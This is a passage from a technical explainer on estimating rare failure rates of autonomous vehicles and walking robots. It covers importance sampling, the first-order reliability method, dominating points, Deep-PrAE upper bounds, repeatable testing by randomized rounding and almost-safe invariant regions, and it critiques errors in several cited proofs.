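The method still has to learn which manoeuvres are dangerous, and ordinary driving contains very few examples. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train the background vehicles despite this scarcity. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the training removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. The neural networks then don't have to pick the dangerous moments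 out of hours of uneventful driving.

The researchers reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than simulated natural driving, without biasing the result. They also tested a real automated car among virtual vehicles on motorway and urban test tracks. A direct Monte Carlo check is impractical on a track because it would require that many times as much physical driving. Several members of the team later contributed to the two-part driving examination by Liu and colleagues.

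## Estimating the rate from the most likely failures

Importance sampling can use much of its computation to learn where the failures are, as it did in the motorway tests by O'Kelly and colleagues. A search for the most likely failure also shows where failures are, and when failures are rare enough, that scenario alone can almost determine the failure rate.

This is possible because rare failures cluster near the limit where failure begins. Of the walking robot's falls from right-hand pushes, 86% occur between −3.5 and −4, and the average fall is only 0.25 beyond the −3.5 limit. Stronger pushes also make the robot fall, but they are too rare to add much to the failure rate. The search has to look for the most likely failures, though, because a search for the hardest fall gives almost no information about pushes near −3.5.

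### Large deviations and the first-order method

Large-deviation theory, the branch of probability about very rare events, gives each scenario x a rate I(x). For normally distributed disturbances, I(x) is half the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is x²/2 for a single push. The most likely failure, x*, is the failing scenario with the smallest I(x).

Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler (2020), in *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory*, prove that under certain conditions, as failures become rarer:

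ln μ / I(x*) → −1

So the leading term of ln μ is −I(x*), and e to the power −I(x*) is a rough estimate of μ. For the walking robot, I(x*) is 6.125, so the estimate is 0.0022, about eight times too high.

Structural engineers developed a more accurate formula in the 1970s, known as the first-order reliability method. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) credits its distance measure to Hasofer and Lind and its probability formula to Rackwitz and Fiessler. The method has three steps:

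1. Rescale the disturbances so that they are independent and each has a standard normal distribution.
2. Find the failing scenario closest to the centre, and call its distance b.
3. Replace the true boundary between safe and failing scenarios with a flat one through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre.

The probability beyond a flat boundary can be read from a table of the normal distribution:

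μ ≈ Φ(−b)

Here Φ(−b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −b. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026), a paper on power grids, points out that for normally distributed disturbances this matches the first-order large-deviation formula, with b = √(2I(x*)).

For the walking robot, b is 3.5 and the estimate is 0.000233. This is only 88% of the true failure rate because the estimate leaves out pushes from the left. The table also shows the improved robot and an imaginary one with limits far beyond those of either robot.

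| Robot's limits | e to the power −I(x*) | First-order estimate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 and 4 | 0.0022 | 0.000233 | 0.000264 |
| −4.5 and 5 | 0.000040 | 0.0000034 | 0.0000037 |
| −9.5 and 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.05 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.06 × 10⁻²¹ |

The first-order estimate becomes more accurate as the robot gets safer, while Monte Carlo testing needs more runs. The rough estimate goes from 8 to 24 times too high, even though its logarithm gets closer to ln μ in relative terms. The theorem covers only the logarithm, so I(x*) alone is not enough for a tester who needs the failure rate itself.

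Both estimates depend on the search finding the true x*. If it stops at −3.7 instead of −3.5, the first-order estimate drops to 0.000108, less than half its value at −3.5. Searches on real software can be much further off. When Warner and colleagues tuned adaptive stress testing on the commercial truck, the average log-probability of the noise ranged from about −1,200 to −7,500, depending on the settings. Because the estimates depend exponentially on the log-probability, a search that reliably causes collisions can still be useless for estimating μ.

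### What breaks the one-point estimate

The flat boundary is exact for the walking robot's right-hand limit because there is only one variable. With more variables, the true boundary can curve. Suppose a robot receives a sideways push and a forward push, both standard normal, and falls if their combined strength √(X² + Y²) exceeds 3.5. The nearest failure is still 3.5 from the centre, so the first-order estimate remains 0.000233. But the robot can now fall in any direction, so its actual failure rate is 0.0022. With ten variables and the same limit on their combined strength, the failure rate is 0.27.

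In that example, the directions together contain far more probability than the flat boundary allows for, although no single direction is more dangerous than the others. Failures that are individually less likely than x* can add up in the same way. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (2018) notes that regions of such failures can accumulate and eventually dominate the probability, and its theorem requires a condition that rules this out.

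The second-order reliability method corrects for curvature near x*. Tong and colleagues compared it with the first-order method on simulated tsunamis caused by random movements of the sea floor. The first-order estimates were below the Monte Carlo results, while the second-order estimates were closer. The researchers also used importance sampling with a normal proposal centred on x*. With only 100 samples per proposal, the results matched the second-order estimates well, including for events far too rare to estimate from their 100,000 Monte Carlo samples.

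Schorlepp and Grafke (2025) show in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations* that the second-order method can remain accurate and computationally practical with many variables when these come from random noise acting continuously over time. They report that the method is commonly considered hopeless for high-dimensional, nonlinear problems. Their result assumes a single most likely failure, and for complicated failure regions they recommend the method as a first step rather than a replacement for sampling. Their software also calculates derivatives of the simulated system, which a tester can't get from a black box.

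Heavy tails cause a different problem, because large-deviation estimates require light-tailed disturbances, meaning that the probability of a large disturbance drops at least exponentially with its size. If the probability of a push stronger than x were instead proportional to 1/x³, two thirds of the falls from the right would involve pushes beyond −4, and one in eight would involve pushes beyond −7. The most likely failure would still be at the limit, but it would no longer represent most of the falls.

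Even with light tails, x* is not always the most probable failure. Tong and colleagues show that the two coincide for normal disturbances but can differ for exponential ones. Suppose a car crashes if two independent delays, both exponentially distributed with the same mean, add up to more than a certain total. Every way of splitting that total between the delays has the same probability density, so no single crash is most probable. The rate I(x) still has a unique minimum among crashes, where the two delays are equal.

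A system may have several failure modes. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) contains an example with a curved boundary and two locally most likely failures, at distances of about 2.9 and 3.1. The nearer one alone would give a failure rate of 0.00183. The paper uses both and obtains 0.00282, compared with 0.00302 from 100 million Monte Carlo samples.

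### Dominating points

The locally most likely failures that together account for nearly all the failure probability are the dominating points. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, define them geometrically. With standard normal disturbances, a set of failing scenarios is a dominating set if every failing scenario x satisfies this condition for at least one member a:

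a · (x − a) ≥ 0

This means x lies on or beyond the flat boundary through a. The set must also contain no unnecessary members. The walking robot has two dominating points, −3.5 and 4. The robot that falls at a combined strength of 3.5 has infinitely many, because covering the failures just outside the circle requires every point on it.

Dominating points show where to centre a proposal for importance sampling. Under certain conditions on the failure region, a mixture of normal distributions with one centred on each dominating point has an "efficiency certificate". This means that, for a fixed relative error and confidence level, the number of runs needed grows only as a power of log(1/μ), while for Monte Carlo testing it grows in proportion to 1/μ. The equal mixture centred on 4 and −3.5 in the previous section is a proposal of this kind, which is why the improved robot needed only slightly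 more runs than the original.

### Errors that the results do not reveal

Suppose a search begins with pushes from the left, finds the limit at 4 and stops. The tester then draws pushes from a normal distribution centred on 4, with a standard deviation of 1. About half of them make the robot fall. After about 450 runs, the tester reports a failure rate of about 0.000032 with a relative standard error of only 10%, although the true rate is eight times higher.

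The estimate is still unbiased, because the proposal can produce pushes below −3.5. But it does so only about 3 times in 10¹⁴ runs. Each of those falls would have a weight of more than 3 billion, and these weights would bring the long-run average up to the correct rate. At a million runs per second, the first such fall would take about a year to appear. Until then, the calculated standard error reflects only the falls from the left.

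Arief and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They consider a system that fails above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred only on γ. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially. If the number of runs grows only as a power of γ, the estimate almost always settles on the probability of the failures above γ alone, and the error calculated from the sample stays small.

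The error depends on how much probability the missed mode contains. If the robot's right-hand limit were −5 instead of −3.5, missing that mode would lower the estimate by only about 1%.

Drawing some pushes from the nominal distribution p, a safeguard Dietrich and colleagues also use when they certify a failure probability, helps little here. If 10% of the walking robot's 450 pushes came from p, 99% of tests would still contain no fall from the right. Reaching a true relative standard error of 10% would take about 3.3 million runs, nearly nine times as many as ordinary Monte Carlo testing needs.

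A separate Monte Carlo test can expose the error if failures are common enough. In 10,000 ordinary pushes, the walking robot falls 2.6 times on average, but the wrong estimate predicts only 0.3 falls. Two or more falls would therefore suggest that the estimate is wrong, and this happens in 74% of such tests. The improved robot would need about 720,000 pushes for an equally good check. The Monte Carlo check is least useful for very safe systems, where testers have the strongest reason to rely on importance sampling.

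Standard methods for learning a proposal can miss dominating points too. Arief and colleagues tried several on an artificial problem with two variables, two dominating points and failure rates that went down to 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ or lower. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method worked well with a mixture of two normals, but someone testing a black-box system wouldn't know that two was the right number.

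### Estimating an upper bound with Deep-PrAE

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, deals with this problem by estimating an upper bound on μ. It is designed to learn a region that contains every failure, even if the region also contains some safe scenarios. An error in the learned region can then make the estimate too high but not too low.

To rule out missed failures, the method assumes that the failure region is orthogonally monotone, meaning that if a scenario ends in failure, so does every scenario that is at least as extreme in every variable. So if the robot survives a sideways push of 3 together with a forward push of 2, it must also survive every pair of pushes in the same directions where neither is stronger. Each safe run proves that a whole rectangle of scenarios is safe, or a box if there are more than two variables.

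The method has two stages. The first learns the failure region:

1. The tester runs scenarios from any search method that produces enough failures, and records which ones fail.
2. A neural network learns to give each scenario a score for how likely it is to fail. Scenarios at or above a threshold count as failures.
3. The tester sets the threshold so that everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the boxes proved safe by actual runs.

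The second stage estimates the probability of that region:

4. An optimiser finds the most likely failure according to the network, removes the part of the region that this point covers, and searches the rest for the next one. It continues until nothing is left.
5. The tester draws samples from a mixture centred on all these dominating points, and weights the ones that the network classifies as failures.

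The search in step 4 is more reliable than a search on the real system because the tester knows the network's formula. Arief and colleagues use networks whose boundaries are made of flat pieces, which lets the optimiser check that no part of the region remains. Step 5 also needs no further runs of the system under test.

For the walking robot, safe runs with pushes of −3.4 and 3.9 could become the dominating points of the learned region. The upper bound would then be 0.000385, as in the earlier example with these two pushes. If the first stage also includes falls at −3.8 and 4.3, the lower bound is 0.000081, and the true rate is between the two bounds.

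The guarantee that comes with the upper bound is a relaxed efficiency certificate:

P(μ̂ < (1 − r)μ) ≤ β

Here r is the allowed relative error and β is the allowed probability of a larger underestimate. As before, the number of runs needed grows only as a power of log(1/μ). The certificate does not limit how far the estimate can exceed μ. A method that always reported a failure rate of 100% would also satisfy it, so the estimate's usefulness depends on how closely the learned region fits the real one.

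In one experiment, the researchers estimated the chance that a random walk of ten steps would rise above a set level. This problem is monotone because making any step larger can never lower the walk's highest point. The upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability. In another experiment, every scenario outside a five-dimensional ball was a failure, so there were infinitely many dominating points. The true rate was about 1 in 100 million, and the first-order estimate would have been more than 1,000 times too low. The cross-entropy method also gave estimates that were too low, even with a mixture of 75 normal distributions, while Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds.

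### The driving experiment

Arief and colleagues also tested a simulated car following another vehicle for 60 seconds. The vehicle ahead randomly changed its throttle or braking every four seconds, so each scenario had 15 variables. The tested car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of equations for following traffic. The version with the weakest brakes could slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second, while Warner and colleagues assumed 7 for the truck.

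Deep-PrAE found 42 dominating points in this version. Using the boxes directly, without a neural network to smooth the boundary, produced 5,644 points, and the search took four times as long. Arief and colleagues report that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds in total, were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. They estimate that Monte Carlo testing would take 3.7 months.

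The relative error of about 1% from the 1,000 runs is the sampling error of the bound, not its distance from the true crash rate. That distance is unknown because the Monte Carlo tests produced no crashes and there was no reference rate. The results do suggest that the estimates from splitting and from the cross-entropy method with a single normal were too low, since both were below the estimate from the cross-entropy method with 64 normals.

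The bound also depends on the assumption of monotonicity. The researchers checked this assumption by plotting pairs of variables from five of the 15 while holding the rest constant. These plots cover at most 10 of the 105 possible pairs, and they can't reveal effects that appear only when three or more variables change together. The researchers describe the driving problem as close to monotone, but their theorem requires monotonicity.

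### When more extreme scenarios are always worse

Monotonicity is most plausible when a scenario has a few variables, each with an obvious dangerous direction, and the system responds in a simple way. If a car can only brake, and the vehicle ahead makes a single emergency stop, a smaller starting gap should not make a crash less likely. Monotonicity is less plausible when the timing of several actions matters. A vehicle that brakes early gives the car behind it time to slow down, which can make braking again later less dangerous. The trained opponent described earlier missed a crash for this reason.

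Another reason for doubt is that software can switch between behaviours. Warner and colleagues' truck planner chooses among possible paths using a hierarchy of rules, and it has separate driving modes and safety overrides. A larger disturbance could trigger an override that a smaller one would not, so the truck might fail only under the smaller one. This kind of reversal has happened with the robot Cassie, which fell under weaker pushes than some it had survived.

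If the assumption is wrong, the upper bound can be too low. Suppose the walking robot also fell at pushes between 2.5 and 2.6. Its failure rate would be about 0.0018, but a tester who had seen it survive pushes of −3.4 and 3.9 would still report an upper bound of 0.000385.

A tester can disprove monotonicity with one pair of runs in which the more extreme scenario is safe and the milder one fails. With many variables, few pairs can be compared. If scenarios have 15 independent variables, the chance that the first of two random scenarios is at least as extreme as the second in all of them is 1 in 32,768. Of the about 50 million pairs among 10,000 runs, only around 3,000 would be comparable in either order. Having many variables also makes the bound looser, because each safe run rules out failures in only a small part of the space.

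Arief acknowledged both problems in a 2025 talk, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*. He recommended the method to testers who need only an upper bound but said it was not very useful for those who want an accurate failure rate. If there is no physical reason to expect monotonicity in a black box, the result is better treated as an estimate than as a guarantee.

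### Looking for more than one failure mode

Other methods search for all the failure modes without assuming monotonicity. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* describes a search that at first favours uncertain scenarios that are probable under p. Its preference for the probable ones fades over time, so the search would eventually cover the whole permitted range. It needs only a pass or fail result from each run, and the test problems included one with two separate failure regions and one with three.

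Covering the range is practical mainly when there are few variables. The grid for the runway detector had 500 values for each of its two variables, and the same spacing with 15 variables would require about 3 × 10⁴⁰ points. The time to fit the model also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

Another approach is to use proposal distributions with heavier tails, which more often produce scenarios far from the failures already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests this on a problem with three failure regions, one of them easy to miss. A light-tailed mixture missed that region and gave a biased estimate. The heavier-tailed version was more likely to find it and gave much better results.

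In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train several normalising flows at once and penalise them for overlapping, which encourages them to settle on different failure modes. They also include a broad exploratory distribution early in training. The tester doesn't have to know the number or location of the modes in advance, but the flows can learn only from failures that some run has come near.

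Generative models can lose a failure mode even after finding it. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained a diffusion model on collisions at a four-way junction. Collisions with cars from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed collisions with cars from other directions.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Wang and colleagues measured collision rates for each direction at a similar junction. If all four directions were equally common there, cars from the north would cause 87% of collisions. A test that found only those collisions would underestimate the failure rate by just 13%, but engineers would not learn about most of the situations in which the car fails.

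## Whether repeated tests give the same number

Monte Carlo testing and importance sampling give the same average result over many repetitions, but a regulator may run a test only once. If a second laboratory then gets a different number, a carmaker can reasonably ask which one counts. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) examined this problem in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, using NADE, the simulated traffic in which selected vehicles occasionally drive dangerously. They tested the same driving program 100 times and got 100 different estimates of its crash rate. The number of runs per test also varied, reaching nearly 90,000 in the longest. With two other driving programs, which were generally less safe, the longest test took only about 4,000 runs.

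### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

NADE keeps running until its estimate looks precise enough. The usual measure is the relative half-width, which *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) defines as half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. At 95% confidence:

relative half-width = 1.96 s / (√n μ̂)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the weighted results so far. Testing stops once this value drops below a chosen threshold. Researchers still propose similar rules. For example, *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing driving software in simulation, requires a narrow interval before testing can end.

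*Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers and a fourth, gives the threshold in the NADE trials as 0.03. This allows each estimate to be about 3% off in either direction, so two sound tests can easily differ by 4%. Getting 100 different estimates is unsurprising, because two weighted averages will almost always differ in some decimal place, but the size of the differences matters to a regulator.

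The number of runs varies for the same reason. With a threshold of 0.2, Monte Carlo testing stops after about 96 failures. For the walking robot, that takes about 363,000 random pushes on average, but roughly one test in three ends more than 37,000 pushes before or after that average. The estimated failure rate is 96 divided by the number of pushes, so a test that ends early gives a higher estimate.

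The rule requires the same relative precision for every system, so safer systems take longer to test. NADE adds another source of variation, because the surrogate models Feng and colleagues use fit some cars better than others.

The rule can also stop a test too early, because the calculated error is too small if the runs missed the largest weights. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example in which the calculated error stayed fairly small throughout a million samples although the estimate was wrong. The paper's proof covers rules based on the variance itself, but dividing by the estimate does not remove the problem. The walking-robot test that missed every fall from the right would have satisfied a threshold of 0.2.

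### How many runs a proposal needs

Capito and colleagues instead fix the number of runs in advance, using a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the proposal q covers the nominal distribution p:

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx

The divergence is zero if q equals p and grows as q neglects scenarios that are common under p. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that importance sampling needs roughly exp(D(p‖q)) runs to estimate averages over p in general, provided that the logarithm of the weights doesn't vary too much. For a rare failure, the relevant quantity is D(p*‖q), where p* is the distribution of failures as they occur in use. The two can point in opposite directions, as they do for the walking robot:

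| How the tester draws pushes | exp(D(p‖q)) | exp(D(p*‖q)) |
|---|---|---|
| From the nominal distribution | 1 | about 3,800 |
| Half around 4, half around −3.5 | about 100 | about 5.5 |
| Only around 4 | about 3,000 | about 800 billion |

These numbers are only thresholds, and a precise estimate takes many more runs. But the last column ranks the proposals correctly. By this measure, the mixture is about 700 times better than Monte Carlo testing, though it appears 100 times worse in the middle column. It does badly there because it undersamples gentle pushes, even though these never make the robot fall.

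Even the figures in the last column can be too low when failures differ greatly in weight. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to approach the true rate as failures become rarer or the number of variables grows. The number of runs must become much larger than p*(x)/q(x) for nearly all failures that would occur in use. With pushes only around 4, that ratio exceeds 13 trillion for every fall from the right, so 800 billion runs would not be enough.

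### Rounding to a shared grid

Even with a fixed number of runs, the estimate varies slightly each time the test is repeated, so Capito and colleagues also round the result. They call a test β-repeatable if two independent executions on the same system give exactly the same number with probability at least 1 − β. A test is γ-reliable if it is β-repeatable and needs at most γ runs for every system in a specified group.

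The rounding comes from computer science. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, introduced it for algorithms that should give the same answer on different samples of data. Capito and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. The regulator chooses β, an error bound τ and the highest failure rate r̄ that it expects of any system in the programme.
2. It calculates the number of runs from these values and from p and q.
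3. It sets up a grid with lines α = 2τ/(1 + β) apart, shifts the grid by a random amount, and gives every tester the same grid.
4. Each tester draws that number of scenarios from q and calculates the weighted estimate.
5. The tester reports the midpoint of the grid interval that contains the estimate.

If two estimates are a distance d apart, and d is smaller than α, the chance that a grid line falls between them is d/α. Without the random shift, a system whose true failure rate lay exactly on a grid line would get different results in about half of all pairs of tests, no matter how long the tests were. The shift makes this unlikely, but if the regulator happens to put a line next to a particular car's failure rate, tests of that car will keep disagreeing, each time by a full grid step.

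Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that the number of runs in each test has to grow in proportion to 1/β², where β is the share of pairs of repeated tests that don't give exactly the same number. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 100 times as many runs.

### The pendulum and the Rabbit robot

Capito and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems. The first was an upright pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The pendulum received a push with a random initial speed of up to 0.9 metres per second in either direction. The second was Rabbit, a two-legged robot that received repeated frontal pushes while walking.

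| | Pendulum | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers tested | 3 | 2 |
| Highest expected failure rate, r̄ | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Error bound, τ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid spacing, α | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Promised chance that two tests match | 60% | 60% |
| Runs per test | 145,800 | 10,939 |
| Tests per controller | 100 | 35 |
| Tests that gave the same result | all | all |

Repeated tests of the pendulum using the old stopping rule, with a threshold of 0.001, never gave the same estimate twice. But that threshold allows errors of only about 0.1% of the estimate, so the differences may have been too small to affect a decision. The estimates averaged close to the true rate, which the researchers knew from trying nearly every possible push.

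The coarse grid explains the identical results better than the formula for the number of runs does. If no failure had a weight above 1, the standard error after 145,800 pendulum runs would be at most about 0.0013, and the grid lines were more than 100 times that far apart. Almost any test of that length would have given matching results on this grid. The bound by Impagliazzo and colleagues suggests that about 3,500 ordinary Monte Carlo runs would have given a 60% chance of matching results, with an error of at most 0.1 in 99% of tests.

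For Rabbit, the researchers compared a controller trained by reinforcement learning with one based on a physical model. The learned controller had the higher failure rate in the rounded results. Under the old rule, with a threshold of 0.13, they paired each of the 35 tests of one controller with each of the 35 tests of the other. The learned controller appeared safer in 35 of the 1,225 pairs, about 3%.

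This is more serious than a difference in the third decimal place, because a regulator could approve the wrong robot. But the pairs come from only 70 tests, and a single test that was far off could account for all 35 wrong rankings. Rounding can also hide real differences. If two controllers' failure rates differed by 0.05, there would be only a 17.5% chance of a grid line between them, and without one the test would normally report a tie.

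### Problems in the proof

The number of runs comes from a bound on the average error. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that after n = exp(D(p‖q) + c) runs:

average error ≤ √μ × [exp(−c/4) + 2√P(ln(p/q) > D(p‖q) + c/2)]

The last probability is for scenarios drawn from p. The tester doesn't know μ, so Capito and colleagues replace it with the highest expected failure rate, r̄. But they write r̄ where the bound requires √r̄. For the pendulum, √0.3 is about 0.55, so the bound on the average error should be 1.8 times as large. With the published number of runs, the argument then guarantees only a 27% probability that two tests match, instead of 60%. For Rabbit, the figure is 32%. With this correction, the repeatability argument works, because the average distance between two estimates is at most twice the average error.

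The proof's claim about large errors has a different gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent results can be far from its expected value. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the condition that every result is between 0 and 1. Capito and colleagues argue that the error of the final estimate cannot exceed 1, but the inequality requires a limit on each weighted result. If a failing run can count for as much as W, the correct form is:

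P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²/W²)

If the largest weight is 10, the same guarantee therefore takes 100 times as many runs, and if the weights are unbounded, there is no guarantee. For the walking robot's mixture of normals with a standard deviation of 1, no fall can have a weight above 0.0044, so the inequality applies. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights have no upper limit. Rabbit's scenarios came from a uniform proposal over a bounded range, so their weights are bounded, but the paper does not report the upper limit. The 2025 follow-up includes W in its version of the inequality.

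Using D(p‖q) instead of D(p*‖q) also means that the published formula always gives the fewest runs when q equals p, because D(p‖q) is never negative and is zero at that point. For ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, where q equals p, the formula would have required about 12,000 runs for the pendulum and 1,400 for Rabbit, far fewer than the researchers used. The formula therefore can't show that importance sampling saves any runs. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) also notes that the underlying bound on the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many runs.

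### Repeatable results for rare failures

An error bound of 0.1 may be acceptable when a pendulum falls in 20% or 30% of runs, but it is useless for rare failures. Suppose a regulator applied the pendulum's settings to the walking robot, with a highest expected failure rate of 0.001 and pushes drawn from p. The published formula would require one run. If the robot stayed up, the reported failure rate would be between 0% and 7%, depending on the random grid. The improved robot would normally get the same result, although it falls 72 times less often.

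A finer grid can solve this if the tester already roughly knows the failure rate. With grid lines 0.00004 apart, or about 15% of the walking robot's failure rate, two tests that use the mixture proposal would match about 60% of the time after 2,400 runs each. A 90% chance of matching would take about 38,000 runs with the mixture proposal and about 21 million with Monte Carlo testing.

The 2025 follow-up tried a fine grid on NADE. The earlier estimates averaged about 1.7 crashes per 10 million tests, and the new error bound was about 3% of that average. Only 5 of 100 pairs of tests gave different numbers, and every estimate was within the error bound of a reference rate from very long tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The longest test used about 1/80 as many runs as the average test under the old rule.

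The claimed saving is doubtful because the new rule for ending the tests contains an error. The rule adapts a bound by Maurer and Pontil that becomes tighter when the results vary little. One term of the bound should be proportional to the largest possible weighted result, but Weng and colleagues use the square of that result. They set this maximum at 0.0001, so squaring it makes the term 10,000 times too small. With the correct term, each test would need at least 412,000 runs, more than four times as many as the longest test under the old rule. The original bound also assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, while the new rule checks the results as they arrive.

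It is also hard to see how such short tests could be so accurate. With 80 times fewer runs, a confidence interval would normally be about nine times wider, or ±27% instead of ±3%. One possible explanation is that the short tests ended before producing the rare, heavily weighted crashes that made some of the older tests so long.

The follow-up's experiments on a humanoid robot are less affected by the error, because the maximum there was 0.7. They measured how poorly the robot followed commands to walk at a given speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated tests used ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, importance sampling and two versions that adapted the proposal distribution during the test. All 40 gave about 0.47. Two tests on the real robot, run a week apart with different sampling methods, both gave 0.39. So different methods can give exactly the same number, at least for a common outcome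 and with an error bound of 0.078.

Repeated tests can give the same number and still be wrong. If several laboratories tested the walking robot with pushes drawn only around 4 and rounded their results to the fine grid, then after enough runs they would nearly always report the same failure rate. That rate would leave out every fall from the right.

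## Comparing safe regions instead of failure rates

Testers can also report where a system stays safe instead of how often it fails, as Weng and colleagues proposed in their paper on safety characterization consensus. For a walking robot, the report might give the range of speeds and pushes within which it stays safe. One reason for the proposal is that a failure rate doesn't identify which states lead to failure. Another is that worst-case and Monte Carlo testers could agree on a safe region without importance weights.

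### What makes a region safe

A state describes the system and its surroundings at one moment, including speeds as well as positions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the example of a robot moving in a straight line towards a wall to explain why speeds matter. If the robot can slow down by 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. At that speed, it is already unsafe 1 metre from the wall, even though it has not hit anything. A robot moving away from the wall is safe at any distance.

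A region Σ is forward invariant if every run that starts inside it stays inside it:

s(0) ∈ Σ implies s(t) ∈ Σ for all t > 0

The system has to stay in the region under every disturbance and every action that the testing policy might take. If the region contains no collisions or falls, a system that starts there never fails.

Suppose the walking robot's state is its lean in degrees, and it falls at 20. At each step, gravity increases the lean by half, the robot corrects it by up to 6 degrees, and a push changes it by up to 2 degrees in either direction. From a lean of 8 degrees, the worst push gives 12 − 6 + 2 = 8, so the robot never gets past 8. From 9 degrees, the worst push gives 9.5, the next gives 10.25, and the robot eventually falls if the pushes continue. The largest safe region is therefore from −8 to 8 degrees.

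No finite number of runs can prove that a black box never leaves a region. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, therefore allowed a small exception. For testing, Weng and colleagues define an almost safe set Φ as a region without failures that satisfies:

P(a run that starts in Φ leaves Φ) ≤ ε

The probability is an average over random starting states in Φ, so a small patch of the region can be unsafe every time if few runs start there. The tester also can't assume that the same ε holds for the next ten seconds when a robot is still in the region after the first ten, because the robot is not in a new random state.

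### Searching for the region

The algorithm by Weng and colleagues begins with a range of states that may be safe and gradually corrects it:

1. The tester covers the range with cells and represents each cell by its central state.
2. The tester picks one of these states at random and runs the system from there under the chosen testing policy.
3. If the run ends in failure, the algorithm removes the starting state, along with any states that earlier runs connected to it.
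4. If the run avoids failure but reaches a state outside the current region, the algorithm adds that state, unless it has already classified it as unsafe.
5. After any change to the region, the count of clean runs goes back to zero. The search stops after ln β / ln(1 − ε) clean runs in a row.
6. The tester repeats the search with smaller cells and smaller values of ε and β.

With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, step 5 requires 2,302 clean runs. This is the zero-failure rule from Monte Carlo testing, where a run counts as a failure if the system leaves the region.

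The algorithm has to both remove states and add them. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* that a method that only removes cells can miss the safe region however many runs it uses. It can throw away safe states because it removes a whole cell after one bad run from the centre, even if other states in the cell are safe. If there are two separate safe regions, a method that only adds states may find only the one where it started.

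If the state can change only by a limited amount in one time step, the system has to pass through a layer near the edge of the region before it can leave. The tester can therefore use fewer runs by starting them only in that layer.

The confidence level is less certain than the formula suggests. The rule for clean runs applies to one region fixed in advance, but the algorithm tests one candidate after another until one passes. Suppose 0.11% of runs leave a candidate region, slightly more than ε allows. That region still has an 8% chance of passing 2,302 runs. If the algorithm tries five such candidates, it has about a one-in-three chance of accepting one.

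Wang and Jungers dealt with a similar problem. In one version of their method, the same runs both choose the region and test it, which raises the required number of clean runs to ln(εβ) / ln(1 − ε), or 9,206 with these settings. For the cell-based algorithm, correcting for 250,000 possible candidates would require about 14,700 clean runs. This is feasible in simulation because the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

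### When different policies find the same region

Weng and colleagues call an action critical if it could take the system out of the current region at the next step. Let U(s) be the set of actions that a testing policy can take in state s, and U′(s, Φ) the set of critical actions there. The critical actions available to the policy are those in both sets:

U\*(s, Φ) = U(s) ∩ U′(s, Φ)

The consensus theorem compares this policy with the nominal one, whose actions and region have a hat. If

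Û\*(s, Φ) = U\*(s, Φ)

in every state sampled during the search, then both policies lead to the same region in the limit:

lim Φ̂ = lim Φ as ε, β and the cell size δ approach 0

The proof relies on the fact that only critical actions can make the algorithm add or remove states. If both policies can take the same critical actions, each will eventually cause the same changes, even if one takes those actions less often.

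In the leaning example, one tester might choose each push at random between −2 and 2 degrees. Another might push as hard as possible in the direction of the lean 99% of the time and choose at random otherwise. Both can choose any permitted push, so both should find the same safe region, from −8 to 8 degrees.

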